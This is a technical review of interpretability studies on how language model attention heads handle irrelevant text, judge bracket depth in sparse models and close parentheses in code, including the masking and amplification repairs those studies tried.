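Kukreja and colleagues separated the two effects and found that removing P accounted for most of the reduction in irrelevant words, while enlarging U gave the right answer more direct support. On the factual questions, the complete mask had little effect on the final prediction. After a long irrelevant paragraph, the log-probability of the right answer rose by 0.28 in GPT-2 XL but fell by 0.02 in Llama.

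### Repairs on four benchmarks

The mask did much better on four benchmarks with added distractors. GSM-IC inserts one irrelevant sentence into each grade-school arithmetic problem, and GSM-DC adds varying numbers of irrelevant quantities to similar problems. HotpotQA mixes two Wikipedia passages that contain the answer with up to eight that do not help. Each PubMedQA question is about one medical abstract, which is presented with up to four irrelevant ones.

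The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Pythia-6.9B. They chose each model's heads on the factual questions and used the same heads on every benchmark. When they rescored the heads on each benchmark, at least nine of the top ten were the same. The table shows the share of lost accuracy that each repair recovered.

| Benchmark | Mask on about 10 heads | Mask on about 20 heads | Oracle patch |
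|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC | 57.3% | 28.8% | 96.7% |
| GSM-IC | 58.5% | 27.8% | 108.8% |
| HotpotQA | 48.5% | 29.5% | 85.5% |
| PubMedQA | 63.3% | 35.9% | 99.3% |
| Average | 56.9% | 30.5% | 97.6% |

Masking more heads recovered less because the larger set includes some that the model needs. These are retrieval heads, which find information already in the prompt (*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, 2026). *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement* (2026) tested their importance by giving Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct records of earlier attempts at a task. Masking the model's top ten retrieval heads removed much of the benefit of those records, while masking ten random heads had little effect.

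The smaller set in *The Intrusion Pathway* excludes the strongest retrieval heads. The larger set is the 20 heads with the highest intrusion scores, and in each of these models 3 to 6 of them are also among the top 20 retrieval heads. Masking those heads hides distractors but can also hide the passage with the answer. This explanation is plausible, but the two sets also differ in size. Benchmark results for a set of 20 heads that includes no retrieval heads would separate the effect of size from the effect of masking retrieval heads.

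For every token the model generates, the oracle patch replaces the whole residual stream at the last position, in a late layer, with its value from a run without the distractors. Nobody could use it in practice, because it requires a copy of the prompt with the irrelevant text already removed, and the model could just answer that prompt. Its high score is also weak evidence about where the problem begins, because in Llama the patch goes in just before the last two of 32 layers, when the answer from the clean run is nearly complete. The figure above 100% for GSM-IC means that patched models did slightly better than they had without distractors.

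The ten-head mask's results were very uneven, which the averages do not show. With eight unhelpful paragraphs, Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 68% to 18%, and the mask raised it to 47%. With four such paragraphs, Llama's accuracy was 44% with or without the mask, and the mask lowered Qwen's from 50% to 46%. On PubMedQA with two added abstracts, three of the four models did not improve. The researchers do not explain why the mask should work for heavy distraction and fail for moderate distraction.

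The coverage is also uneven. The GSM-IC figure comes from two models, Mistral at 46% and Llama at 71%. For PubMedQA, an appendix gives 45.3% recovery across the conditions with results for all three repairs. Using that figure instead of 63.3% would lower the overall average to about 52%.

Someone also has to label the text that the heads should ignore, because the mask does not separate relevant passages from irrelevant ones. When a prompt contained both a helpful and an irrelevant sentence, hiding both from the intrusion heads made the right answer less likely in Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

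### Are intrusion heads and entrainment heads the same?

Intrusion heads and entrainment heads both make words from the irrelevant text more likely, but they seem to be different heads in Llama 3.1 8B. None of the model's 20 highest-scoring intrusion heads is among the 36 entrainment heads that Niu and colleagues found for capitals.

| | Entrainment heads | Intrusion heads |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers find them | Search for heads whose removal widens the right answer's lead over a context word | Rank heads by attention to irrelevant text and loss of direct support for the right answer |
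| Position in Llama 3.1 8B | 3 of 36 in the last third of the layers | 17 of the top 20 in the last third |
| Repair | Switch off the whole head | Block its attention to part of the prompt |

The lack of overlap is weak evidence by itself. Twenty heads chosen at random would include an average of 0.7 of the 36 entrainment heads, and about half the time they would include none. The comparison also uses the heads for only one relation, and the search for those heads gives different results each run.

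The difference in position is more convincing, but the methods may contribute to it. The intrusion score counts only direct effects on the logits, which may favour heads near the end of the network. Switching off a head also captures its effects through later components, so a search that uses this method can find heads in earlier layers. The two sets of heads could be performing successive steps in one process.

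Intrusion heads differ more clearly from retrieval heads in most models. When the prompt contained a helpful sentence, masking the heads in Llama that ranked highly only for retrieval lowered the right answer's logit by 0.49, compared with 0.06 for those that ranked highly only for intrusion. In Pythia, masking the retrieval-only heads lowered it by 0.07 and masking the intrusion-only heads by 0.11, so a head with a low retrieval score is not always safe to mask.

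### How far the findings extend

*The Intrusion Pathway* is a recent preprint, and no independent team seems to have tested its heads or its mask yet. The benchmark results for the mask come from base models with about 7 billion parameters, while most people use chat models, which may be less affected by irrelevant sentences. In Liu and Chu's experiments, a true statement about another subject lowered the accuracy of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B from 79.4% to 44.7%, but that of the chat version only from 79.2% to 73.0%.

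Those two versions also differ in their top ten intrusion heads, six of which they share. Masking the chat version's ten heads changed the right answer's logit by less than 0.02 after either short or long irrelevant text. For the chat version, Kukreja and colleagues report benchmark results only for the oracle patch.

Larger models have the problem too. One irrelevant sentence reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy from 57.8% to 40.8% on a version of GSM-IC that scores only the first token of the answer. Here, too, the researchers tried only the oracle patch.

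The closest outside evidence comes from a different task, finding a fact in a long text. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Yinuo Liu (2026) hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long text and asked for the code. When the rest of the text was neutral, such as random words, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 answered at least 96% of the questions correctly, even with 32,000 tokens. When the text contained other statements of the same form as the one with the answer, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% in texts of 8,000 tokens or more.

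Most of the drop in accuracy came from statements that gave the river a different code. In five models, with texts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 97% to 100% without such a statement and 25% to 52% with one. Liu also measured how much attention the correct statement still received from the eight heads that normally attended to it most. This explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how far the correct code's log-probability fell, while text length explained 2% to 8%. Liu did not alter the attention, so the result is a correlation, but it is what one would expect if similar statements compete for a fixed total of attention.

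Liu also tried hiding neutral text from every head while leaving the position numbers of the other words unchanged. At 32,000 tokens, accuracy fell by 46 percentage points, although the same text had done no harm when visible. Hiding text is therefore not the same as deleting it. The mask on intrusion heads is much narrower, affecting about ten heads at one position, but its side effects also need testing in long prompts.

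Neutral text did almost no harm in Liu's task, whereas a sentence about computers weakened "Berlin". An important difference is that the river's code is in the prompt, while the model has to recall the capital of Germany from memory. In HotpotQA and PubMedQA, the extra passages are of the same kind as the passages with the answer, so the two may compete for attention, as Liu's rival statements do. Some of the accuracy that the mask recovered may therefore have been lost to competition between similar passages, rather than to unrelated sentences like "Computers are useful".

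## A head that judges bracket depth by an average

Researchers could only partly explain the heads in Llama-2 and Llama 3.1, because many components contribute to each behaviour and each component connects to almost everything else. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead trained small models with so few connections that a person can follow them. One of these models has to decide whether to end a Python list with one closing bracket or two. It relies mostly on two attention heads, whose rule is simple enough that the researchers could work out which prompts would make the model fail.

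### A model with few enough connections to read

The models resemble GPT-2, and most have 8 layers. They were trained on Python code that OpenAI generated with versions of GPT-4. After every training step, the training program set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The matrices started dense, and the program kept gradually fewer weights over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels, the individual numbers that make up the residual stream. This discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

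Even a sparse model contains much more than any one task needs. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible completions, and searched for the smallest set of nodes, or circuit, that could do each task. A node is a single neuron, one channel of a head's queries, keys or values, or a point where a layer reads or writes one residual channel. The search works much like the differentiable masking that Niu and colleagues applied to whole heads, but it minimizes a combination of task error and the number of nodes left on. Gao and colleagues kept the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right completion.

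Switching off a node means replacing its activation with its average over the training data, which is called mean ablation. A circuit is sufficient if the model can still do the task with everything outside the circuit ablated, and necessary if the model fails when only the circuit is ablated. The circuits were generally both sufficient and necessary, and about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same training loss.

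### From opening brackets to a decision

In the bracket task, the model must close a flat list such as `[a, b` with one bracket and a nested list such as `[ [a, b], [c, d` with two. The tokenizer has a separate token for `],`, so a closing bracket on its own is unlikely to end an inner row that is followed by another.

The vector for an opening bracket writes to three residual channels. In layer 2, one value channel of head L2H125 adds these up, which makes it a detector for opening brackets. The head's queries are nearly zero and its keys are the same at every position, so all its attention scores are about equal. The softmax then gives each of the n tokens in the context a weight of 1/n. If the detector is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, the head writes:

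depth signal = (1/n) × sum of the detector over all n tokens = (number of opening brackets) / n

This signal goes into residual channel 1249, and its strength encodes whether the text is outside a list, in a flat list or in a nested list.

Head L4H80 turns the signal into a yes-or-no decision. Its query grows with the depth signal, and so do the scores it gives to the tokens. Those scores compete with an attention sink, which in this model is a learned number b in the softmax's denominator instead of a token. If S is the sum of exp(score) over all the tokens, then:

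attention to the tokens = S / (S + exp(b))

When S is about 1/55 of exp(b), the tokens receive 1.8% of the attention and the head writes almost nothing. When S is 55 times exp(b), they receive 98%, and the head writes a positive value that makes two closing brackets more likely. The sink therefore sets the threshold between flat and nested lists.

### Why the rule fails in both directions

A toy example shows that an average is a poor substitute for a count. Suppose the model closes a list with two brackets whenever the depth signal is above 0.18. This threshold and the token counts below are invented.

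| Prompt | Opening brackets | Tokens | Depth signal | Brackets predicted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short nested list | 2 | 8 | 0.25 | Two | Two |
| Long nested list | 2 | 16 | 0.125 | One | Two |
| Short flat list | 1 | 8 | 0.125 | One | One |
| Flat list after two stray brackets | 3 | 14 | 0.21 | Two | One |

The long nested list and the short flat list have the same signal, so no threshold can separate them. One bracket in n tokens gives the same average as two brackets in 2n tokens. If every flat list has one opening bracket and every nested list has two, a single threshold can work only if the longest prompt has less than twice as many tokens as the shortest.

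Real nested lists have some more room, because each new row adds another opening bracket. But the circuit as described doesn't subtract for closing brackets, so the signal measures how common opening brackets are in the text so far rather than how deeply the list is nested. An earlier list should therefore raise the signal even if it was closed properly.

Gao and colleagues demonstrated the problem by putting a comment above a flat list of five numbers. The comment read "Don't get distracted:" followed by an unmatched opening bracket. The model then closed the list with two brackets. Python ignores comments, but L2H125 gives a bracket in a comment the same weight as any other token.

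Lengthening the list is enough to cause the opposite failure. The researchers tested nested lists of up to about 70 elements. As the lists grew, the activation of channel 1249 fell, and so did the probability of the correct ending, until the model assigned a higher probability to a single bracket. They call this context dilution, and it occurred in both the complete model and the pruned circuit.

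The activations fall as the averaging rule predicts, but perhaps not by as much. In Gao and colleagues' chart, they fall from roughly 0.28 to 0.1, a factor of about three. A strict average over the list alone would fall by a factor of about seven between 10 and 70 elements. Other text in the prompt, additional brackets in the list or a constant part of the signal could each make the decline gentler.

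The fault is in the QK circuit of L2H125, which doesn't separate the current list from the comment above it and gives every comma and number as much weight as a bracket. The OV circuit correctly passes on whether a token is an opening bracket.

### A head that could count

The softmax doesn't make dilution inevitable. Gao and colleagues also traced how one of their models closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A head in layer 10 has a key that marks the opening quote, so it attends to that token rather than the text in between. Lengthening the string should harm this head much less than lengthening the list harms L2H125.

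Copying that solution exactly would not work for brackets. If a head attended only to opening brackets, its weights would add up to one whether there was one bracket or three, and it would write the same thing each time. Adding a sink would solve this if each bracket got the same score as the sink and every other token got a far lower one. One bracket would then receive 1/2 of the attention, two would receive a total of 2/3, and three a total of 3/4, almost regardless of the length of the list. The head's output could distinguish one bracket from two in a long list, although a stray bracket in a comment would still distort it.

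It is unclear why training produced the average instead. A better method may not have helped much on the training data. Part of that data was deliberately simple and repetitive code, and most of these models processed no more than 256 tokens at once, so very long lists were probably rare.

### Did pruning create the average?

A circuit can look simple because of the way researchers extracted it. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* repeated the method on short English stories. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits, but the pruned circuits did not always work the way the original models did.

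One of the examples looks a lot like L2H125. The task was to choose "he" or "she" to match a name earlier in the sentence. In the original model, one head attended strongly from the last token to the name. Pruning removed all of that head's query and key nodes, so it attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the remaining value channels responded strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. Uniform attention combined with a selective detector can therefore be an artifact of pruning.

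The dilution experiment is the best evidence that the complete model does not direct L2H125's attention to the brackets. If it did, adding numbers to the list should make little difference. But the complete model failed on long lists, and its failures correlated with the strength of channel 1249. This is good evidence that the complete model uses the average, although long lists might also cause errors in some other way. Holding channel 1249 at its short-list level while the list grows would show how much of the error comes from the weaker signal.

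The replication raises wider doubts about pruning. The fellow invented a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a sentence with a male name and "when" after one with a female name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the ordinary pronoun task. A small circuit that performs a task is therefore weak evidence that the original model performs it that way, or at all.

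Pruned circuits also made wrong predictions about new prompts. In another task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. The prompts used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by picking the gender opposite to the second person's. When both people had the same gender, the original model was right 81% of the time. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits were almost always wrong on the same-gender prompts. The bracket circuit did much better on this kind of test, because the researchers used it to find real failures in the model.

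These results don't apply directly to the bracket circuit. The fellow mostly used zero ablation, which gave smaller circuits than mean ablation, and later thought that mean ablation might have been more faithful. But a commenter who works on splitting model weights into simple parts argued that with either method, a search that can delete enough nodes can choose ones whose effects cancel to produce exactly the right answer. The commenter recommended testing a circuit by ablating random or adversarially chosen subsets of the other nodes, instead of always removing all of them.

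Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful under causal scrubbing, a stricter test than mean ablation. It requires the result to stay the same when an irrelevant node takes any value it had on other training text, not only its average. In their early experiments, this was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. They still preferred mean ablation to activation patching between paired prompts, because patching misses anything the two prompts share. For example, one of their tasks depends on whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching would miss the part of the circuit that copies the name.

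### What the researchers simplified by hand

The bracket circuit is also more complicated in the model than in the researchers' description. Attention in layer 3 amplifies the depth signal, and the last MLP helps turn the output of L4H80 into logits. The researchers left both out of their description and scaled up the earlier signals to compensate.

This can hide a separate computation, so they tested whether a simple linear function could replace each part. Deleting the layer-3 contribution to channel 1249 raised the loss on general training text by 0.004 nats per token, but replacing it with a scaled copy of the layer-2 signal raised the loss by only 0.0007. For the MLP, the increases were 0.000269 and 0.000058. The substitute avoided about four fifths of the increase in both cases, so these parts are mostly redundant, but the remaining fifth shows that they also do something else.

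The account is also limited to this one task. The six channels in the final circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the parts that Gao and colleagues left out have another 1,217. Most of those connections presumably serve other purposes. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without already knowing which task to look for. They say they are "reasonably confident" in their account of the brackets, compared with "confident" for closing strings.

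### Dense models and the cost of sparsity

The dilution attack also worked on dense models of similar capability. Gao and colleagues take this as proof that the attack does not depend on a peculiarity of sparse weights. That makes the result more useful, because nearly all models in use are dense. But the attack's success does not show that the dense models average a bracket detector. A dense model could fail on a long list for some other reason, and parenthesis errors in ordinary code models involve many heads of varying reliability.

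Some indirect evidence suggests that sparse and dense models work in similar ways. Tokens that are hard for one to predict tend to be hard for the other, and the correlation is about as strong as between dense models trained from different random starting points. The researchers also trained "bridges", which translate activations between a sparse model and a dense one. They prompted a dense model with a string that began with a double quote, and changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quote. When they translated this change into the dense model, it became much more likely to predict a single quote. The effect was weaker in a second task, about whether a line should end in a colon. The same experiment with the depth signal would directly test whether a dense model uses something like it.

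"Similar capability" is also a low standard here. The researchers estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models that perform equally well. OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, the released version of the model with the bracket circuit, has about 0.4 billion parameters including the zeros, and a dense model that matches it is probably much smaller. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a large current model miscounts brackets, since such a model has seen far more code and may have learned a better rule.

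The computing time is hard to reduce because graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's scattered zeros break up those blocks. On Nvidia's H100, the hardware built for multiplying blocks performs about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models will probably never match the capabilities of the leading dense ones. They also had trouble scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. OpenAI says in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) that large parts of even these models remain uninterpreted.

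### Attempts to avoid training from scratch

Work from 2026 looks for ways to get readable circuits with fewer resources. One such method, deleting the smaller weights of a trained model, may not make the circuits any smaller. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) tested this on transformers that classify images. With 70% of the weights removed, the average circuit's share of the model's nodes grew by 0.70 percentage points under mean ablation, and by 1.09 points when the ablated nodes instead took their values from a different image. With 90% removed, it grew by 1.46 points under mean ablation but by only 0.18 under the other method, which is too little to distinguish from zero. Part of the apparent effect of sparsity therefore came from the ablation method.

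In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) replace each weight matrix W of an existing dense model with an approximation AB, the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros. The product's output is a sum of separate paths, each of which reads from a few input channels through A and writes to a few output channels through B, so researchers can ablate one path at a time.

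This method used less than 1% of the data that competing methods needed to reach the same accuracy, and its circuits had fewer connections. Yan and colleagues applied it to one MLP matrix in a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. In GPT-2 small, they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices at once, which required some further training because the small errors in each matrix add up. Their tasks included the indirect-object sentences about Mary and John but not brackets. The method greatly reduces the resources needed for sparse training, but the main tests of its circuits still rely on mean ablation.

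Another option is to make the activations sparse instead of the weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time. They asked a language model to describe what each neuron responds to and use the description to pick out new examples. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for the neurons of a dense model with the same loss. About a dozen neurons were enough to reproduce most of the individual predictions they examined. However, the constraint applies only to the MLPs, while the faulty step in the bracket circuit is in an attention head. Korznikov and colleagues also point out that tests of a circuit's faithfulness remain indirect, because nobody knows the true circuit to compare it with.

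*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* examines weight-sparse models more broadly than studies of a few hand-picked circuits do. Its automated method uses a language model to write a short explanation of when a given weight matters, then checks that explanation on new text. Explanations passed this check for 17% to 35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models and 5% to 9% in two dense ones. Sparse training clearly helps, but most weights in the sparse models still have no explanation that passes.

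## Closing parentheses in code, where unreliable heads outweigh reliable ones

In OpenAI's sparse model, one averaging head supplied the signal for bracket depth, so the model made errors when that head's rule failed. In dense models, many heads and neurons affect how many brackets come next, and they often promote different answers. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Miller and colleagues (2025) examined seven dense models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. They argue that the models contain components that promote the right number of closing parentheses, and that errors occur when less reliable components outweigh them.

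### Four prompts with different numbers

The models had to finish a line of Python such as `print(str(str(454`, which needs three closing parentheses. All seven tokenizers have single tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses, and split longer runs. Rai and colleagues therefore made four sub-tasks, one for each token. They put a comment above the code stating what to print, to make the model less likely to add more digits to the number.

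| Sub-task | Comment | Code to complete | Correct next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | `#print the string 454` | `print(454` | `)` |
| Two | `#print the string 454` | `print(str(454` | `))` |
| Three | `#print the string 454` | `print(str(str(454` | `)))` |
| Four | `#print the string 454` | `print(str(str(str(454` | `))))` |

Prompts within a sub-task differ only in the number, a random integer from 100 to 999. Each sub-task has 350 training prompts for ranking components, 150 development prompts for choosing settings and 150 test prompts.

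Every model closed one or two parentheses almost perfectly (the lowest score was 99%). Three and four were harder.

| Model | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 83% |

Size alone does not explain these scores, since GPT-2 XL fails every prompt that needs three parentheses while the much smaller GPT-2 Medium gets 93% of them right. Many scores are close to 0% or 100%, which is less surprising because the prompts in a sub-task are nearly identical.

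### Scoring each component as if it predicted alone

Rai and colleagues took each component's output at the last position and projected it onto the output directions of the four parenthesis tokens, as in direct logit attribution. They marked the component as correct on a prompt if:

component's logit for the right token ≥ its highest logit for the three wrong tokens

For example, a head that adds 0.8 to `)))`, 0.5 to `))))` and less to the other two tokens is correct when the code needs three parentheses and wrong when it needs four, regardless of what the whole model predicts. A component that ranked the four tokens at random would be correct 25% of the time. The researchers counted a component as a "sound mechanism" if it was at least 70% accurate on more than one sub-task.

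They scored individual MLP neurons the same way, after discarding those that could hardly affect the answer. They kept a neuron only if at least one of the four tokens was among the 50 it could raise most or the 50 it could lower most.

The table shows how many of CodeLlama-7b's components reached 70% accuracy, by the number of sub-tasks on which they did so.

| Components | One sub-task | Two | Three | All four |
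|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads (of 1,024) | 27 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| MLP neurons | 852 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Only 34 heads were accurate on any sub-task, and most of those were accurate on just one. The exception is L30H0, which was right almost 100% of the time on all four. By this measure, it does better than the full CodeLlama model, which averages 96.00%. No other model had a head accurate on all four sub-tasks.

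However, the comparison favors L30H0, because the head only has to rank the right token above three others, while the full model has to rank it above the whole vocabulary. A head could pass this test even if its output raised some unrelated word far more than any parenthesis.

A component can be highly accurate on a single sub-task without counting parentheses. One that always ranks `)` first scores 100% when one parenthesis is needed and 0% otherwise. Many of the 27 heads and 852 neurons may just promote the same token regardless of how many parentheses are needed.

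### What the two kinds of head read

L30H0 attends mainly to the name of a function whose parenthesis is still open. In GPT-2 XL, L30H16 attends to the open parenthesis and is accurate on every sub-task except the one with four. CodeLlama's L30H2, which isn't accurate on any sub-task, spreads its attention over many words and attends most to the beginning-of-text token.

That token is often an attention sink, so L30H2 may add almost nothing to the prediction, in which case its poor accuracy would do no harm. The accuracy score depends only on how a component ranks the four tokens, so a head with a tiny output can score as badly as one with a large output.

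An unreliable head can also attend to the right word. *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion* (Miller, Rai and Yao, 2025), an earlier study of CodeLlama, found that L27H24 attends to nearly the same words as L30H0 but promotes `))` regardless of how many parentheses are missing. This helps when the code needs two and hurts when it needs three or four. The fault in L27H24 is therefore in its OV circuit, whereas L30H2 seems never to attend to the relevant word.

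The earlier study used 168 more varied prompts. They mixed the constructors `str`, `list` and `set`, had up to 12 opening parentheses, and often included some that were already closed. L30H0 still favoured the right token, which is good evidence that it responds to the parentheses still open rather than to prompt length. The full model got 88% of these prompts right, and all its errors were on lines that had nine to eleven opening parentheses and needed three more closing ones.

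Meta built CodeLlama by training Llama 2 further on code, and Rai and colleagues' results for Llama2-7b include heads with the same numbers. In Llama2-7b, L27H24 is accurate only when the answer is two, so its fixed preference probably predates the extra training. L30H0 is accurate only for two and three in Llama2-7b, and training on code seems to have extended its range to one and four. The model's accuracy on four rose from 1% to 87%.

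### Raising right and wrong tokens together

Accuracy compares tokens with one another, so it doesn't show how many of them a component raises at once. Rai and colleagues measured this by saying that a component promotes a token if the token's logit is at least half the highest logit that the component gives to any token in the vocabulary. They then calculated:

recall = share of prompts needing a token on which the component promotes it

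precision = share of prompts on which the component promotes a token that actually need it

Half of the prompts in each test required the token being tested, and the rest came equally from the other three sub-tasks. A component that always promotes `))` would therefore have 100% recall and 50% precision for that token.

Averaged over the sub-tasks, most components had low recall and low precision. A few had high recall, but none had high precision. Components that promote the right token usually promote wrong ones too, which the researchers call noisy promotion. This seems to be true even of L30H0. A head that adds 4 to the logit of `))))` and 2.5 to the logit of `)))` has promoted both under this definition, even though it ranks them correctly. Whether a component causes errors therefore depends on the difference between the logits it adds to the right and wrong tokens, not on its precision.

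For neurons, some of the noise is unavoidable. A neuron's output is a fixed vector v multiplied by a coefficient m that depends on the input, so its effect on the logit of token t is:

effect(t) = m × (v · u(t))

Here u(t) is the output direction of t. Changing m scales all the effects together, and a negative m reverses them. The neuron therefore ranks the token with the highest v · u(t) first when m is positive and the token with the lowest first when m is negative, so at most two of the four tokens can come first.

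CodeLlama's neuron L19N11 can promote tokens from either end of its list. Its coefficient averages −1.04 on prompts that need one parenthesis, which promotes `)`, and 1.29 on prompts that need four, which promotes `))))`. But `)))` is also near the top of the list, so the neuron promotes that token whenever it promotes `))))`. The head that confused "in mind" with "in bay" in the small attention-only models had a similar limitation, because its input could only scale a fixed set of effects.

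Many small errors of this kind can outweigh one good head. Suppose a line needs four parentheses. One sound head adds 3 to the logit of `))))` and 1 to that of `)))`. Thirty weaker components each add 0.2 to the right token and 0.3 to the wrong one. (These numbers are invented.)

| Source | `))))` (right) | `)))` (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound head | 3 | 1 |
| Thirty weaker components | 6 | 9 |
| Total | 9 | 10 |
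| Total with the sound head doubled | 12 | 11 |

Each weak component favours the wrong token by only 0.1, but together they favour it by 3, which outweighs the sound head's lead of 2 for the correct token. Doubling the sound head's output reverses the result.

### Amplifying the reliable heads

Rai and colleagues turned this idea into a repair called RASTEER, short for "rank and steer". It ranks components by the number of sub-tasks on which they are at least 70% accurate, breaking ties by F1 score, which is 2PR / (P + R) for precision P and recall R. It then multiplies the outputs of the top components by a factor between 1.1 and 2, chosen for each model on the development prompts. It amplifies the same heads on every sub-task and at every position in the text, since in practice nobody would know in advance how many parentheses a line needs or where they go.

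Amplifying five heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to 100% on the sub-task with three parentheses, and amplifying ten raised it from 0% to about 100% on the one with four. With 60 heads amplified, every model reached about 100% on every sub-task, except GPT-2 Small on the one with four parentheses. Amplifying neurons instead helped little, particularly in the smaller models. In GPT-2 XL, amplifying 60 neurons had no effect on the sub-task with three parentheses.

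The choice of heads mattered. For comparison, the researchers used activation patching to rank heads by causal importance, then amplified the highest-ranked ones. This worked about as well as RASTEER in models with more than a billion parameters, but it failed on four parentheses in the three smaller GPT-2 models, even with 60 heads. This may be partly because this kind of patching needs prompts that the model answers correctly. The GPT-2 models answered none of the prompts with four parentheses correctly, so their rankings had to come from easier sub-tasks, whereas RASTEER could use the training prompts for all four sub-tasks.

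Amplification could have damaged the models' other abilities, so the researchers tested three models on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python programming problems. With the top 20 heads amplified, CodeLlama solved one fewer problem (30.48% to 29.87%), Pythia one more (10.36% to 10.97%) and Llama2-7b nine more (11.58% to 17.07%). Llama2-7b's gain is encouraging, but nothing shows that it had previously failed those problems because of parentheses. With up to 60 heads amplified, CodeLlama and Pythia lost 1 to 1.5 percentage points.

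Rai and colleagues also tried RASTEER on arithmetic, with prompts of the form "number, operator, number, equals sign". All the numbers and answers were between 0 and 500, so that each answer was a single token. They amplified the 30 heads with the highest recall.

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 17.5% → 17.5% | 19.7% → 23.7% |
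| Pythia-6.9b | 25.4% → 31.7% | 0% → 2.5% | 14.4% → 34.7% | 19.9% → 34.8% |
| "GPT-3 8b" | 82.3% → 84.3% | 87.9% → 88.0% | 74.1% → 80.1% | 78.2% → 79.9% |

OpenAI never released the weights of GPT-3, so the last model is presumably Llama-3 8b, which is on the paper's list of models. The average gain over the 12 combinations is about 5 percentage points. The largest gain is Pythia's 20 points in multiplication, and Pythia still gets almost two thirds of those problems wrong. If these models have reliable heads for arithmetic, amplifying them by this method corrects only a small share of the models' errors.

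### Did the unreliable heads cause the errors?

One version of the claim is true almost by definition, because the final logits are sums over all components. Whenever a wrong token beats the right one, the contributions in its favour must outweigh those against it (leaving aside normalization). The more informative claim is that the wrong token's lead comes from many unreliable heads and neurons, since it could instead come from a single MLP, or from a general preference for `)))` because it is more common in code than `))))`.

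Amplification doesn't distinguish between these causes. If the amplified heads together favour the right token by M, and the multiplier is α, their direct effect on its lead is:

new lead = old lead + (α − 1) × M

In the invented example, the old lead is −1 and M is 2, so doubling the head produces a lead of +1. The formula doesn't depend on where the −1 came from, so the repair would have worked just as well if one MLP had added 6 and 9 in place of the thirty weak components. Since α is at most 2, a successful repair shows that M exceeds the wrong token's lead, if the effect is mainly direct. That supports the first half of the claim, that useful information was already present in the model but had too little influence.

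Some evidence does point to MLPs. In CodeLlama, Miller and colleagues compared the right token with the token that has one fewer parenthesis. Only a few heads contributed to the wrong token, and only slightly. For two and three parentheses, the most noticeable contributions against the right token came from MLPs. These were averages over prompts that the model mostly answered correctly, so they don't establish what happens when it fails.

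A direct test would remove only the unreliable heads and check whether the errors disappear. Rai and colleagues do not report one. Miller and colleagues had suggested suppressing heads like L27H24 as future work, and *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) has since removed heads that promote errors in multi-step reasoning.

Several of Rai and colleagues' results also complicate their explanation. In Pythia, amplifying either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads raised accuracy on four parentheses to about 100%. The success of one set therefore cannot show that its heads were the ones being overshadowed, because any sufficiently strong push towards the right token may be enough.

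Amplifying Llama2-7b's top ten heads raised its accuracy on four closing parentheses from 1% to about 100%. Yet none of its heads both meets the paper's standard for a sound mechanism and is accurate on four. The two heads that generalise are L30H0, which is accurate on two and three parentheses, and L27H15, which is accurate on one and two. The four heads that are accurate on four parentheses are accurate on no other number, so they may have a fixed preference for `))))`. Amplifying such heads could fix the errors without making better use of any head that counts parentheses.

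RASTEER's failure to repair GPT-2 Small is also hard to explain. Like GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Small has one head that is accurate on four parentheses, and the F1 scores of the two models' top 60 heads have similar distributions. If the balance between reliable and noisy heads explained the errors, the two models should respond similarly to RASTEER. Rai and colleagues conclude that some unexplored factor is responsible.

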